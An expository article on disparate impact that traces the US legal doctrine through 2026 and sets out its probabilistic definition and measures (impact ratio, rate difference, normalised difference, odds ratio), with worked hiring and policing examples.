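# Disparate impact in classification: its definition in probability and its measurement in labelled data

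## The legal idea and the terms needed to measure it

Disparate impact is a term from United States anti-discrimination law for a rule or practice that is worded the same for everyone but disadvantages one group, such as one race or sex, more than another. Since the 2010s, computer scientists and statisticians have also used the term for a property of classification, the sorting of people into a fixed set of categories, such as when a bank approves or refuses loans or an employer screens job applicants. In this statistical sense, a process has disparate impact when the distribution of its outputs differs by race, sex or another protected characteristic. The definition depends only on frequencies, which anyone with the records can compute, and not on the decision-maker's reasons.

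### From *Griggs* to the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The obvious breach is disparate treatment, in which an employer treats a person worse because of one of those characteristics, for example by refusing to interview women for a driving job. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a rule that did not mention race. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school education or a pass on a standardised intelligence test for jobs outside its lowest-paid department. The Court cited 1960 census figures showing that 34 per cent of the state's white men had finished high school, against 12 per cent of its black men. It also cited another case, in which 58 per cent of white candidates and 6 per cent of black candidates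 passed a set of tests that included the ones Duke Power used.

The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because, in its view, Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Neither the diploma nor the test was significantly related to how well people did the work. Showing such a relation would have given the company a defence, and job-relatedness has remained the main defence for employers. From the start, the legal idea combined a gap between groups, which is the only part that can be measured by counting, with the lack of a good reason for that gap.

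*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) was partly a dispute over which gap to count. Non-white workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery compared the cannery jobs, which were mostly held by non-white workers, with the other jobs, which were mostly held by white workers. The Court held that this contrast was not enough, and that claimants had to identify the particular practice that produced the disparity. Two years later Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that is hostile to much of the doctrine, describes the statute's three steps. First, the claimant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business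 necessity. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact. The Act defines neither "job related" nor "business necessity", and much of the current dispute is over how strictly to interpret those terms.

The Act also does not specify how large a gap has to be. Federal agencies had already set a working figure in 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, an investigator calculates the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group. If a group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of "adverse impact",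 the Guidelines' name for disparate impact. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass a test, the women's rate is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 of the men's, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

The rule is a screen, so a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on a handful of people. The Supreme Court has treated the figure as no more than a rule of thumb. The rule had practical force because an employer whose procedure had an adverse impact had to validate it by producing evidence that the procedure predicted performance, sampled the actual work, or measured a trait that the work required. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for the first kind of evidence alone.

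### The law at the end of 2026

Disparate impact is still in the statute, but the federal executive has largely stopped enforcing it. The change came on 23 April 2025, when Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (White House, 2025), made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president cannot amend a statute by order, so the order directs agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, including those under Title VII, and to review pending investigations and existing court settlements. It also directs the Attorney General to begin repealing the disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money, and to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws.

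The order has had its greatest effect on Title VI. The Justice Department rescinded its own rules in December 2025 without the usual public comment, as the law firm Dorsey (2025) noted. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department followed in July. The Education Department's rule had mattered most for school discipline, since schools suspend and expel black students more often than others. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that sixty civil rights and education groups objected, saying that discrimination is not always explicit. The repeals leave little federal protection against disparate impact under Title VI. Private individuals cannot sue for it, as the law firm McGuireWoods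 (2025) pointed out, so only the agencies could act on it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule in April 2026 that ends its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (*US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Fair housing groups sued the following month. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations (HUD, 2026). Removing them would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 holding that the Fair Housing Act itself covers disparate impact.

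The doctrine began in employment law, where the Uniform Guidelines apply. In September 2025 the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges that relied on disparate impact. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII was unconstitutional. It argued that nearly every hiring criterion affects some groups more than others, so an employer who faces liability for the gap itself has a reason to adjust results by race, which is also discrimination. The chief example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed the others and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment.

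The Office's remedy is to treat disparate impact as a way of detecting probable intent. An employer would then have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements would count as job-related unless the claimant showed otherwise. *Griggs* fits this view poorly, because the Court ruled against an employer whom the lower courts had cleared of discriminatory intent. The Office replies that the risk of intent was still serious, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair historical point, but the Court did not rest its decision on it and said that good intent would not make the requirements lawful.

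The Uniform Guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared. The Office objected to their validation requirements and to a separate regulation on affirmative action, but did not mention the four-fifths threshold. The threshold is still at risk because it is in the same document. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines from January 2027, but would not bind other agencies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October a rescission of the commission's decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review, which is the last step that has been clearly confirmed.

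In October 2026 the EEOC also rescinded its 2012 guidance on screening job applicants by criminal record (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report each year how many men and women, and how many people of each race and ethnicity, they employ in ten broad job categories. In July the commission proposed dropping this requirement, calling the data "unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws" (Greene 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). In December it voted 2–1 to end the collection (Hsu 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).

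None of this repeals Title VII or overrules *Griggs*. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts, and workers can still bring their own disparate-impact suits. Employers therefore still have reason to check their hiring tests, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) pointed out within two weeks of the opinion. State law gives them another reason. Fourteen state attorneys general declared in September 2026 that federal and state civil rights protections remained enforceable and that they would enforce them, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). Colorado has passed a law to keep the federal reporting format for its own employers, according to the law firm Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*.

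European Union law has a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice is unlawful if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive contains no equivalent of the four-fifths figure.

### Groups, labels and a table of counts

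Under any legal regime, measuring disparate impact requires knowing each person's group and what happened to them. The annual reports that the EEOC has voted to end supplied only part of this information, because they counted the people a company employed but not those it rejected.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on the basis of which the law restricts discrimination. Its values divide people into groups. A label is the recorded outcome for one person, which here is one of a few categories with no numerical scale. A labelled dataset has one record per person, and here each record includes a label and a protected attribute. Records may also include other information, such as qualifications or years of experience, but the basic measures of disparate impact use only the label and the protected attribute.

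Take an invented dataset of 1,000 people who applied to one company. The protected attribute has three values, A, B and C. The company offered each applicant an office job, a warehouse job or nothing, and that result is the label. Counting the applicants with each combination of group and label gives a table of counts, which statisticians also know as a contingency table:

| Group | Office job | Warehouse job | No offer | Total |
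|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 120 | 240 | 600 |
| B | 60 | 120 | 120 | 300 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| All | 320 | 260 | 420 | 1,000 |

The raw counts mislead as soon as the groups differ in size. Groups A and B each received 120 warehouse offers, but A had twice as many applicants. Group C has by far the fewest people without an offer, and yet its members were the most likely to get none. Dividing each count by the total of its row removes the effect of group size, and the result is the label distribution of each group:

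| Group | Office job | Warehouse job | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Each row adds up to 1. Groups A and B have the same share of applicants without an offer, but their office and warehouse shares are swapped. Group C has the same office share as B and the same warehouse share as A, and a larger share of applicants without an offer than either.

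These shares are conditional probabilities. Write P(y) for the probability that an applicant drawn at random from the 1,000 has label y, and P(y | g) for the probability of that label when the draw is from group g alone; the vertical bar reads "given". The general rule divides the probability of both things together by the probability of the condition:

P(y | g) = P(y and g) / P(g)

Of the 1,000 applicants, 600 are in group A, and 240 are in both group A and the office-job category, so P(office | A) = 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40. The formal definition of disparate impact compares this kind of conditional probability, P(y | g), with the overall probability, P(y).

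The order of the terms around the bar matters. P(office | A) is the share of group A's applicants who got office jobs, 0.40. P(A | office) is the share of office jobs that went to group A, 240 / 320 = 0.75. The second figure is weaker evidence of favouritism than it may seem, because group A supplied 60 per cent of the applicants. A claim that three-quarters of a company's office staff come from one group is of this second kind, and it is little evidence about the hiring process without the makeup of the applicant pool. The comparison in *Wards Cove* had the same weakness.

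The bottom row of the second table is the average of the three rows above it, weighted by group size. For office jobs it is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.32. Because group A is the largest, the overall shares are closer to A's than an unweighted average would be. If the three groups were the same size and the shares within each stayed the same, the overall office share would be about 0.27, even though no applicant's chances, given their group, would have changed.

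## The definition: outputs that do not depend on the protected attribute

Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, state the statistical definition of disparate impact for any process that starts from a person's recorded characteristics and ends in a label. They write x_p for the protected part of the record and y for the label. The process has no disparate impact if

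P(y | x_p) = P(y) for every label y and every protected value x_p.

Under this condition, learning someone's group does not change the probability of any label. The condition fails if even one pair of group and label violates it. In the hiring data, P(office) is 0.32 and P(office | A) is 0.40, so the condition fails. All nine pairs in the data violate it.

The condition has no threshold, so a gap of half a percentage point violates it just as a gap of forty points does. Aghaei and colleagues built an index, the DIDI, to measure how far a dataset falls short. The condition concerns only the outputs of a process, so the process may be a statistical model, a committee or a single recruiter.

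### Equal distributions and independence

If the condition holds, every group has the same label distribution, because each group's distribution equals the overall one. The reverse is also true. Suppose a label's share is the same number q in every group. The overall share is the average of the group shares, weighted by group size, and an average of identical numbers is that number:

P(y) = Σ P(g) × q = q

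Here the sum runs over the groups, whose weights P(g) add up to 1. Comparing A's row with B's and C's is therefore enough to check for disparate impact, without the bottom row of the table.

The condition also amounts to statistical independence. Two things are independent when the probability of both together is the product of their separate probabilities. The rule for conditional probability gives P(y and x_p) = P(y | x_p) × P(x_p), and if P(y | x_p) equals P(y), the right-hand side becomes P(y) × P(x_p), which is exactly that product. This version shows what the hiring data would look like without disparate impact. Group A is 60 per cent of the applicants and 32 per cent of all applicants got office jobs, so independence puts 0.60 × 0.32 × 1,000 = 192 people in the first cell. The same sum fills in the rest:

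| Group | Office job | Warehouse job | No offer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 156 | 252 | 600 |
| B | 96 | 78 | 126 | 300 |
| C | 32 | 26 | 42 | 100 |
| All | 320 | 260 | 420 | 1,000 |

The totals match the real ones, and only the counts inside the table differ. Group A actually received 240 office jobs, 48 more than it would have under independence. Group B received 36 fewer and group C 12 fewer.

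Independence is symmetric. Dividing the product by P(y) instead of P(x_p) gives P(x_p | y) = P(x_p), which means that the people with any given label have the same mix of groups as the whole pool. Group A makes up 60 per cent of the applicants but holds 75 per cent of the office jobs, which shows the same dependence as the hiring rates do. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fairness Through Awareness* that, under independence, knowing the outcome a person received gives an outsider no clue to the person's group.

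With three groups and three labels, four comparisons are enough to check all nine equations, because each row of shares adds up to 1 and the overall row is an average of the others. With two groups and two labels, one comparison is enough, and most of the early literature worked with that case.

### Where the condition came from

Computer scientists first required models' predictions to be independent of a protected attribute to remedy bad training data. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009) posed the problem of finding an accurate model that meets this requirement for a given two-valued attribute. In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, Calders and Verwer (2010) applied the requirement to naive Bayes, a simple method that estimates the probability of each label from how often each characteristic occurs with it. They reasoned that biased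 human decisions may have produced the labels, in which case a model that copies the labels well copies the bias. They tried adjusting the probability of a positive decision, training a separate model for each group and balancing the results, and treating the unbiased label as a hidden variable to estimate.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, brought in the legal name and the four-fifths figure with it. For them a dataset has disparate impact if the minority group's rate of favourable outcomes is at most 0.8 of the majority's. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, kept the name and dropped the threshold. Writing ŷ for a model's decision and z for membership of one of two groups, they require

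P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1).

Aghaei and colleagues cite this work as a source for their own definition, which extends it to any number of groups and labels.

Even within computer science, disparate impact has a loose meaning and a strict one. If a company hires 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90, which is disparate impact under the 2019 definition but not under the 2014 one.

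del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, list several other names for the strict condition: statistical parity, demographic parity, group fairness, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking. Most of these names originally referred to the case of two outcomes, but the version that allows more than two is now standard. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) defines demographic parity as equal selection rates across all groups for each class, which is equivalent to Definition 2.1 of Aghaei and colleagues. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) notes that practitioners also use the condition, particularly in human resources.

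### Disparate treatment

Disparate treatment has a formula of its own. Write x for everything on a person's record apart from the protected attribute. A process is free of disparate treatment if

P(y | x, x_p) = P(y | x).

A person's group must not change the probability of a label once the rest of their record is fixed. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) illustrates this requirement with a twin test, in which two people who share every characteristic except gender should receive the same prediction.

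The two formulas differ only by the x behind the bar, but the difference matters. Suppose the company in the hiring data ignores the applicant's group and looks only at whether the applicant has a diploma. It gives office jobs to half of those who have one and a tenth of those who do not. Suppose also that 75 per cent of group A's applicants have diplomas, against 25 per cent in B and C. The office rate is then 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.40 in group A and 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.20 in B and C, which are the rates in the table. The whole disparity in office jobs can therefore arise without any disparate treatment.

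This is what happened in *Griggs*, and it is why deleting the protected attribute from a dataset guarantees little, since other characteristics can carry the same information. Dwork and colleagues call these redundant encodings, and cite a study that could use the stated preferences of a man's male friends on Facebook to predict whether he was interested in men. Redlining is an older example, in which banks refused loans to whole neighbourhoods whose residents were mostly not white. A rule that refuses everyone in a neighbourhood passes the twin test, since the neighbourhood is part of x. del Barrio and colleagues note that US law can nonetheless treat redlining as disparate treatment when the lender chose the neighbourhood in order to exclude a group. The formula does not account for intent, so it is narrower than the legal idea here.

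The company could equalise the office rates by explicitly using group membership. It could offer office jobs to 40 per cent of A's diploma holders and 8 per cent of A's other applicants, and to 80 per cent and 16 per cent of the corresponding applicants in B and C. Every group's rate would then be 0.32, which would remove the disparate impact in office jobs. But an applicant with a diploma would be twice as likely to be offered an office job in group B as in group A. The Supreme Court objected to something similar in *Ricci*.

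The company can satisfy both conditions only if a diploma makes no difference to the chance of an office job. Let p be the chance of an office job with a diploma and q the chance without one, the same for everybody. The gap between the rates in A and B is then (0.75 − 0.25) × (p − q), which is zero only if p equals q. If the groups differ in a characteristic, a process that uses only that characteristic, and uses it in the same way for everyone, will have disparate impact.

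### Error rates and under-representation

A third condition requires equal error rates, and it needs one more piece of information, the correct label for each person. It holds if the chance of each kind of misclassification, given the correct label, is the same in every group. Zafar and colleagues call a failure of this condition disparate mistreatment. They separate the three ideas with an invented police stop of six pedestrians. Here the police have three possible rules for whom to stop:

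| Person | Bulge in clothing | Near a crime scene | Has a weapon | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Man 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | – |
| Man 3 | no | yes | no | stop | – | stop |
| Woman 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | – | stop |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Woman 3 | no | no | yes | – | stop | – |

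Under Rule 1 the police stop all three men and two of the three women, which is disparate impact. There is no disparate treatment, because Man 1 and Woman 1 have the same recorded features and get the same decision, as do Man 2 and Woman 2. Under Rule 3 the police stop two men and two women, so there is no disparate impact. The error rates also match, since in each sex the police miss one of the two people with weapons and stop the one person without. But Rule 3 has disparate treatment, because Man 2 and Woman 2 have the same recorded features and the police stop only the woman. Rule 2 also has equal stop rates, but it has disparate treatment and its error rates differ between men and women.

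Only the error condition uses the weapon column, so the disparate impact condition is more practical where nobody trusts the recorded answers. Zafar and colleagues recommend it for recruitment and lending for this reason. Where reliable answers exist, they think it can mislead, because some gaps between groups may be justified. Aghaei and colleagues prove that if the true labels have no disparate impact, a model with equal error rates will not have any either.

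Disparate impact is different from a shortage of members of some group, though people also confuse the two. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023), a study of twenty collections of face photographs labelled by emotion, distinguishes representational from stereotypical bias. Representational bias is an uneven mix of groups, such as 45 per cent white, 45 per cent black and 10 per cent Indian faces, whatever their labels. Stereotypical bias is an association between group and label, such as women being over-represented among the faces labelled happy. Disparate impact is a form of stereotypical bias. The table of independent counts above has no disparate impact, although group C is only a tenth of the applicants, and a dataset with equal numbers of women and men can have a great deal of it.

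The condition applies only to the people in the pool, regardless of how the pool was formed. If a company's advertisements put off most of the qualified people in group C, but the few who apply are hired at the same rate as everyone else, the hiring data will still satisfy the condition. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their version, which uses only the dataset at hand, not a wider population.

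### Lotteries and badly chosen candidates

Suppose the company holds a lottery that gives each of the 1,000 applicants a 32 per cent chance of an office job, a 26 per cent chance of a warehouse job and a 42 per cent chance of nothing. This process satisfies the definition exactly, since an applicant's group cannot affect the draw. The resulting dataset usually will not, because Group C should get 32 office jobs on average but will probably get a few more or a few fewer in any one draw. Refusing everybody also satisfies the definition, and *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) observes that a constant prediction satisfies statistical parity trivially.

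A lottery treats the groups alike, so the definition seems right to count it as free of disparate impact. But the fact that a lottery satisfies the condition is a reason not to make the condition the only goal. Dwork and colleagues describe a lender with two loan advertisements, one with better terms for people with good credit and one for people with bad credit. Suppose nearly everyone in a minority group has bad credit, and the lender must treat people with similar credit similarly while showing the better advertisement equally often to both groups. The lender can then do little except show everyone the same advertisement or choose between the two at random with the same odds for everyone. The diploma example led to the same result.

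More troublingly, a company can satisfy the condition in bad faith. Suppose that the company gives office jobs to 32 per cent of each group, choosing the most able applicants in A and B but deliberately choosing people in C who cannot do the work. The rates are equal, so there is no disparate impact. A year later the company can point to the poor record of its employees from group C as a reason to hire fewer of them. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It can also happen without malice, since an employer who picks at random from C and carefully from the other groups will build up the same record more slowly. Dwork and colleagues report a milder form in firms where auditors check that enough minority candidates get interviews, but nobody checks that the strongest ones do.

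Whether a statistical condition can detect this depends on what the dataset records. If it records ability, able people in C fare worse than equally able people in A, which is disparate treatment. If it does not, the data may show neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact. Dwork and colleagues instead propose that any two people who are similar for the purpose at hand should face similar probabilities of each outcome. This rules out the trick, but it requires an agreed measure of similarity between people, which they concede is among the hardest parts of their scheme.

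### Several protected attributes at once

So far each person has had one protected attribute. In Definition 2.1, x_p collects all the protected attributes on the record, so with sex and race the groups are the combinations of the two, and the condition applies to each combination. This is a stronger demand than checking sex and then race. Take a population with equal numbers in four cells and these rates of favourable outcomes:

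| | Race 1 | Race 2 | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Women | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Both sexes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An auditor finds that men and women get the favourable outcome at the same rate, 0.4, and so do the two races. Yet men of race 1 are three times as likely to get it as men of race 2. The outcome is independent of sex and independent of race, but it is not independent of the pair, because P(favourable | man, race 1) = 0.6 while P(favourable) = 0.4.

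If all four combinations of sex and race have the same rate, men and women must also have the same rate, because the rate for men is an average of the rates for men of each race. Checking the combinations therefore also checks each attribute separately.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the extreme case, a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. Its acceptance rate is 50 per cent for each sex and each race, but either 100 per cent or zero for every combination of the two. They named the pattern after the drawing of electoral districts to suit one party, and they found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for making models fair still often satisfy the condition for each attribute separately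 while substantially violating it for combinations.

People check attributes one at a time because the number of combinations grows quickly. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 groups, and ten make 1,024, which is more than the number of applicants in the hiring data. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) objects that splitting people so finely loses the statistical power that made group comparisons attractive. Kearns and colleagues consider the estimation manageable and worry more about the computing time needed to search so many groups. The views differ partly because Kearns and colleagues weight each group's gap by its share of the population, so a large gap in a tiny group counts for little. Definition 2.1 has no such weight, so a gap in a single group of three people can violate it.

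The definition also has to limit what counts as a group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Restricting groups to those defined by combinations of protected attributes rules out that objection. The choice of protected attributes still comes from outside the mathematics, usually from the law.

### Labels with no order

Definition 2.1 is meant for labels that are categories, such as office job and warehouse job. For numerical labels such as salaries, Aghaei and colleagues compare only the group averages, because requiring whole continuous distributions to match would make their models too hard to compute. Categories have no average, and any difference between groups in any label's share breaks the condition, whether or not anyone is worse off.

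Žliobaitė thinks that discrimination also requires the outcomes to be "polar", meaning that some are better than others. A loan is better than no loan, a gold client package is better than a silver one, and interest at 3 per cent is better than 5. If no outcome is better than another, nobody has been treated worse. By this test, if office and warehouse jobs are equally good, the difference between groups A and B is not discrimination, since it lies only in which job the successful applicants got.

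There are good reasons to count only disadvantages as disparate impact. American and European legal doctrines concern disadvantage, not mere difference. Zafar and colleagues could find disparate impact in their example only by assuming that pedestrians would rather not be stopped. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) holds that independence is the right moral standard where the decision itself distributes the benefit and everyone deserves it equally, which presupposes a benefit. The strict condition can also rule out models that seem harmless. In an example from *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022), gender affects how much people like thrills, and a model uses that liking to predict who wants to go bungee jumping. Its predictions fail the condition because they depend on gender, but it is hard to see who has been wronged.

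Every shift should count because labels often have no ranking when they are made. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertising network that sorted web users into 66 marketing segments, one of them called "White Picket Fences". The segments had no obvious best or worst, but a credit card company used them to decide which card to show each visitor, and some cards have worse terms than others. If the segments had been independent of race, any decision based on them alone would also have been independent of race.

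If each label y has a value v(y), a group's score can be defined as the average value its members receive, Σ v(y) × P(y | g). Groups with the same label distribution have the same score whatever the values are. If some label's share differs between two groups, giving that label the value 1 and every other label 0 produces unequal scores. Definition 2.1 is therefore equivalent to requiring equal scores for every choice of values, while Žliobaitė asks about the values that apply in the case at hand.

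In the hiring data, the ranking of groups A and B depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. With an office job worth 2, a warehouse job worth 1 and no offer worth 0, group A scores 1.0, B scores 0.8 and C scores 0.6. If both jobs are worth 1, A and B tie at 0.6 and C scores 0.4. If the warehouse job pays better and is worth 2, with the office job worth 1, B scores 1.0, A scores 0.8 and C scores 0.6. Group C comes last whenever both jobs are worth more than no offer, so an auditor can call its position a disadvantage without deciding which job is better. To compare A and B, the auditor has to find out what the jobs pay.

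## Measures for two outcomes: ratio, difference and odds

Most analysts avoid ranking several labels by reducing them to two, favourable and unfavourable. They can then measure disparate impact by comparing each group's rate of favourable outcomes. In the hiring data, counting any job offer as favourable gives groups A and B a rate of 0.60 and group C a rate of 0.40. Counting only office jobs as favourable gives A a rate of 0.40 and B and C a rate of 0.20 each.

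Researchers commonly compare two such rates in four ways. In the formulas below, p is the rate of a reference group, usually the one analysts expect to be better off, and q is the rate of the comparison group.

### The four formulas

The impact ratio is q / p. It equals 1 when the rates are equal and 0 when nobody in the comparison group gets the favourable outcome. It has no upper limit, and it does not exist if nobody in the reference group gets the favourable outcome. Feldman and colleagues write it as

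Pr(C = YES | X = 0) / Pr(C = YES | X = 1),

where C is the decision, X = 1 marks the majority group and X = 0 the minority. Their threshold for disparate impact is a value of at most 0.8.

They also restate the test in terms of medical diagnosis, treating a favourable decision as a positive test result for belonging to the majority and calculating its likelihood ratio, p / q. A dataset has disparate impact if this ratio is above 1.25, which is 1 / 0.8. For office jobs, with group A as the reference and everyone else as the comparison group, p / q is 0.40 / 0.20 = 2. The odds that a random applicant belongs to A are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Multiplying 1.5 by 2 gives odds of 3 to 1 that a person with an office job belongs to A, which is equivalent to A's 75 per cent share of the office jobs.

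The two versions differ only when the ratio is exactly 0.8. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a test, there is disparate impact under the first version but not the second. The second matches the Uniform Guidelines, whose threshold is a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

The rate difference is p − q. It runs from −1 to 1, equals 0 when the rates are equal, and is negative when the comparison group does better. Žliobaitė calls it the mean difference and describes it as the most popular measure in early work on non-discriminatory machine learning. The difference converts easily into numbers of people. A's rate for offers of any kind is 0.20 higher than C's, so at A's rate 20 more of C's 100 applicants would have had an offer.

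The rate difference can seldom reach 1, because the group sizes and the number of favourable outcomes limit it. The company made 320 office offers and group A had 600 applicants. The most unequal allocation would give all 320 to A, for a rate of 320 / 600 = 0.53 in A and 0 elsewhere. If there were more jobs than applicants in A, the most unequal allocation would give everyone in A a job and leave all the failures to the others. Žliobaitė covers both cases with one formula for the largest possible gap:

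d_max = the smaller of P(favourable) / P(reference group) and P(unfavourable) / P(comparison group)

The normalised difference is (p − q) / d_max, which for office jobs is 0.20 / 0.53 = 0.375. It equals 0 when the rates are equal and 1 when they are as unequal as the totals allow. Žliobaitė lists −1 as the opposite extreme, but this holds in general only if the analyst recalculates d_max with the groups swapped. If all 320 office jobs went to the 400 applicants outside A, the rates would be 0 and 0.80, and the formula with the original d_max would give −0.80 / 0.53 = −1.5.

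The odds ratio compares odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds ratio = p(1 − q) / q(1 − p)

The odds ratio ranges from 0 to infinity, and 1 means equality. Statisticians like it because it follows directly from the coefficients of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If we draw one applicant at random from group A and one from everyone else, the chance that only the applicant from A has an office job is 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, and the chance that only the other one does is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. The odds ratio is the ratio of these two chances, 0.32 / 0.12 = 2.67, and the rate difference is 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20.

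These are the results for three comparisons in the hiring data:

| Favourable outcome | Comparison | Impact ratio | Rate difference | Normalised difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offer | B against A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Any offer | C against A | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.25 |
| Office job | Everyone else against A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 2.67 |

The first row shows no disparity, although two-thirds of the offers to group B were for the warehouse, compared with one-third of the offers to group A. No formula can measure that difference when every offer is counted as the same outcome.

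### When the measures disagree

The second and third rows have the same rate difference but different ratios. The measures diverge much more when the favourable outcome is very rare or very common. Suppose that an employer accepts 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women, that another accepts 60 and 30 per cent, and that at a third 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women pass a background check. With equal numbers of men and women, and men as the reference group, the four measures are:

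| Rates | Impact ratio | Rate difference | Normalised difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 2.02 |
| 60% and 30% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 3.50 |
| 98% and 90% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 5.44 |

A woman has half a man's chance of selection at each of the first two employers, so the impact ratio is the same. But if women had the same chance as men, 10 more of every 1,000 women who apply would be selected at the first employer and 300 more at the second. The ratio measures how unequal the chances are, and the difference measures how many people would have had a different outcome.

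The normalised difference is also the same for the first two employers, despite its name. When there are no more favourable outcomes than people in the reference group, p cancels out of its formula. If r is the impact ratio, the result is

normalised difference = P(reference group) × (1 − r) / [P(reference group) + P(comparison group) × r]

It then depends only on the impact ratio and the relative sizes of the groups.

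The background check passes the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.92. But 2 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women fail the check, so women are five times as likely to fail. The rate difference is 0.08 whether the analyst counts passes or failures. Counting failures inverts the odds ratio to 0.18, which is an equally strong association. Only the impact ratio shows a small disparity when the analyst counts passes and a large one when the analyst counts failures.

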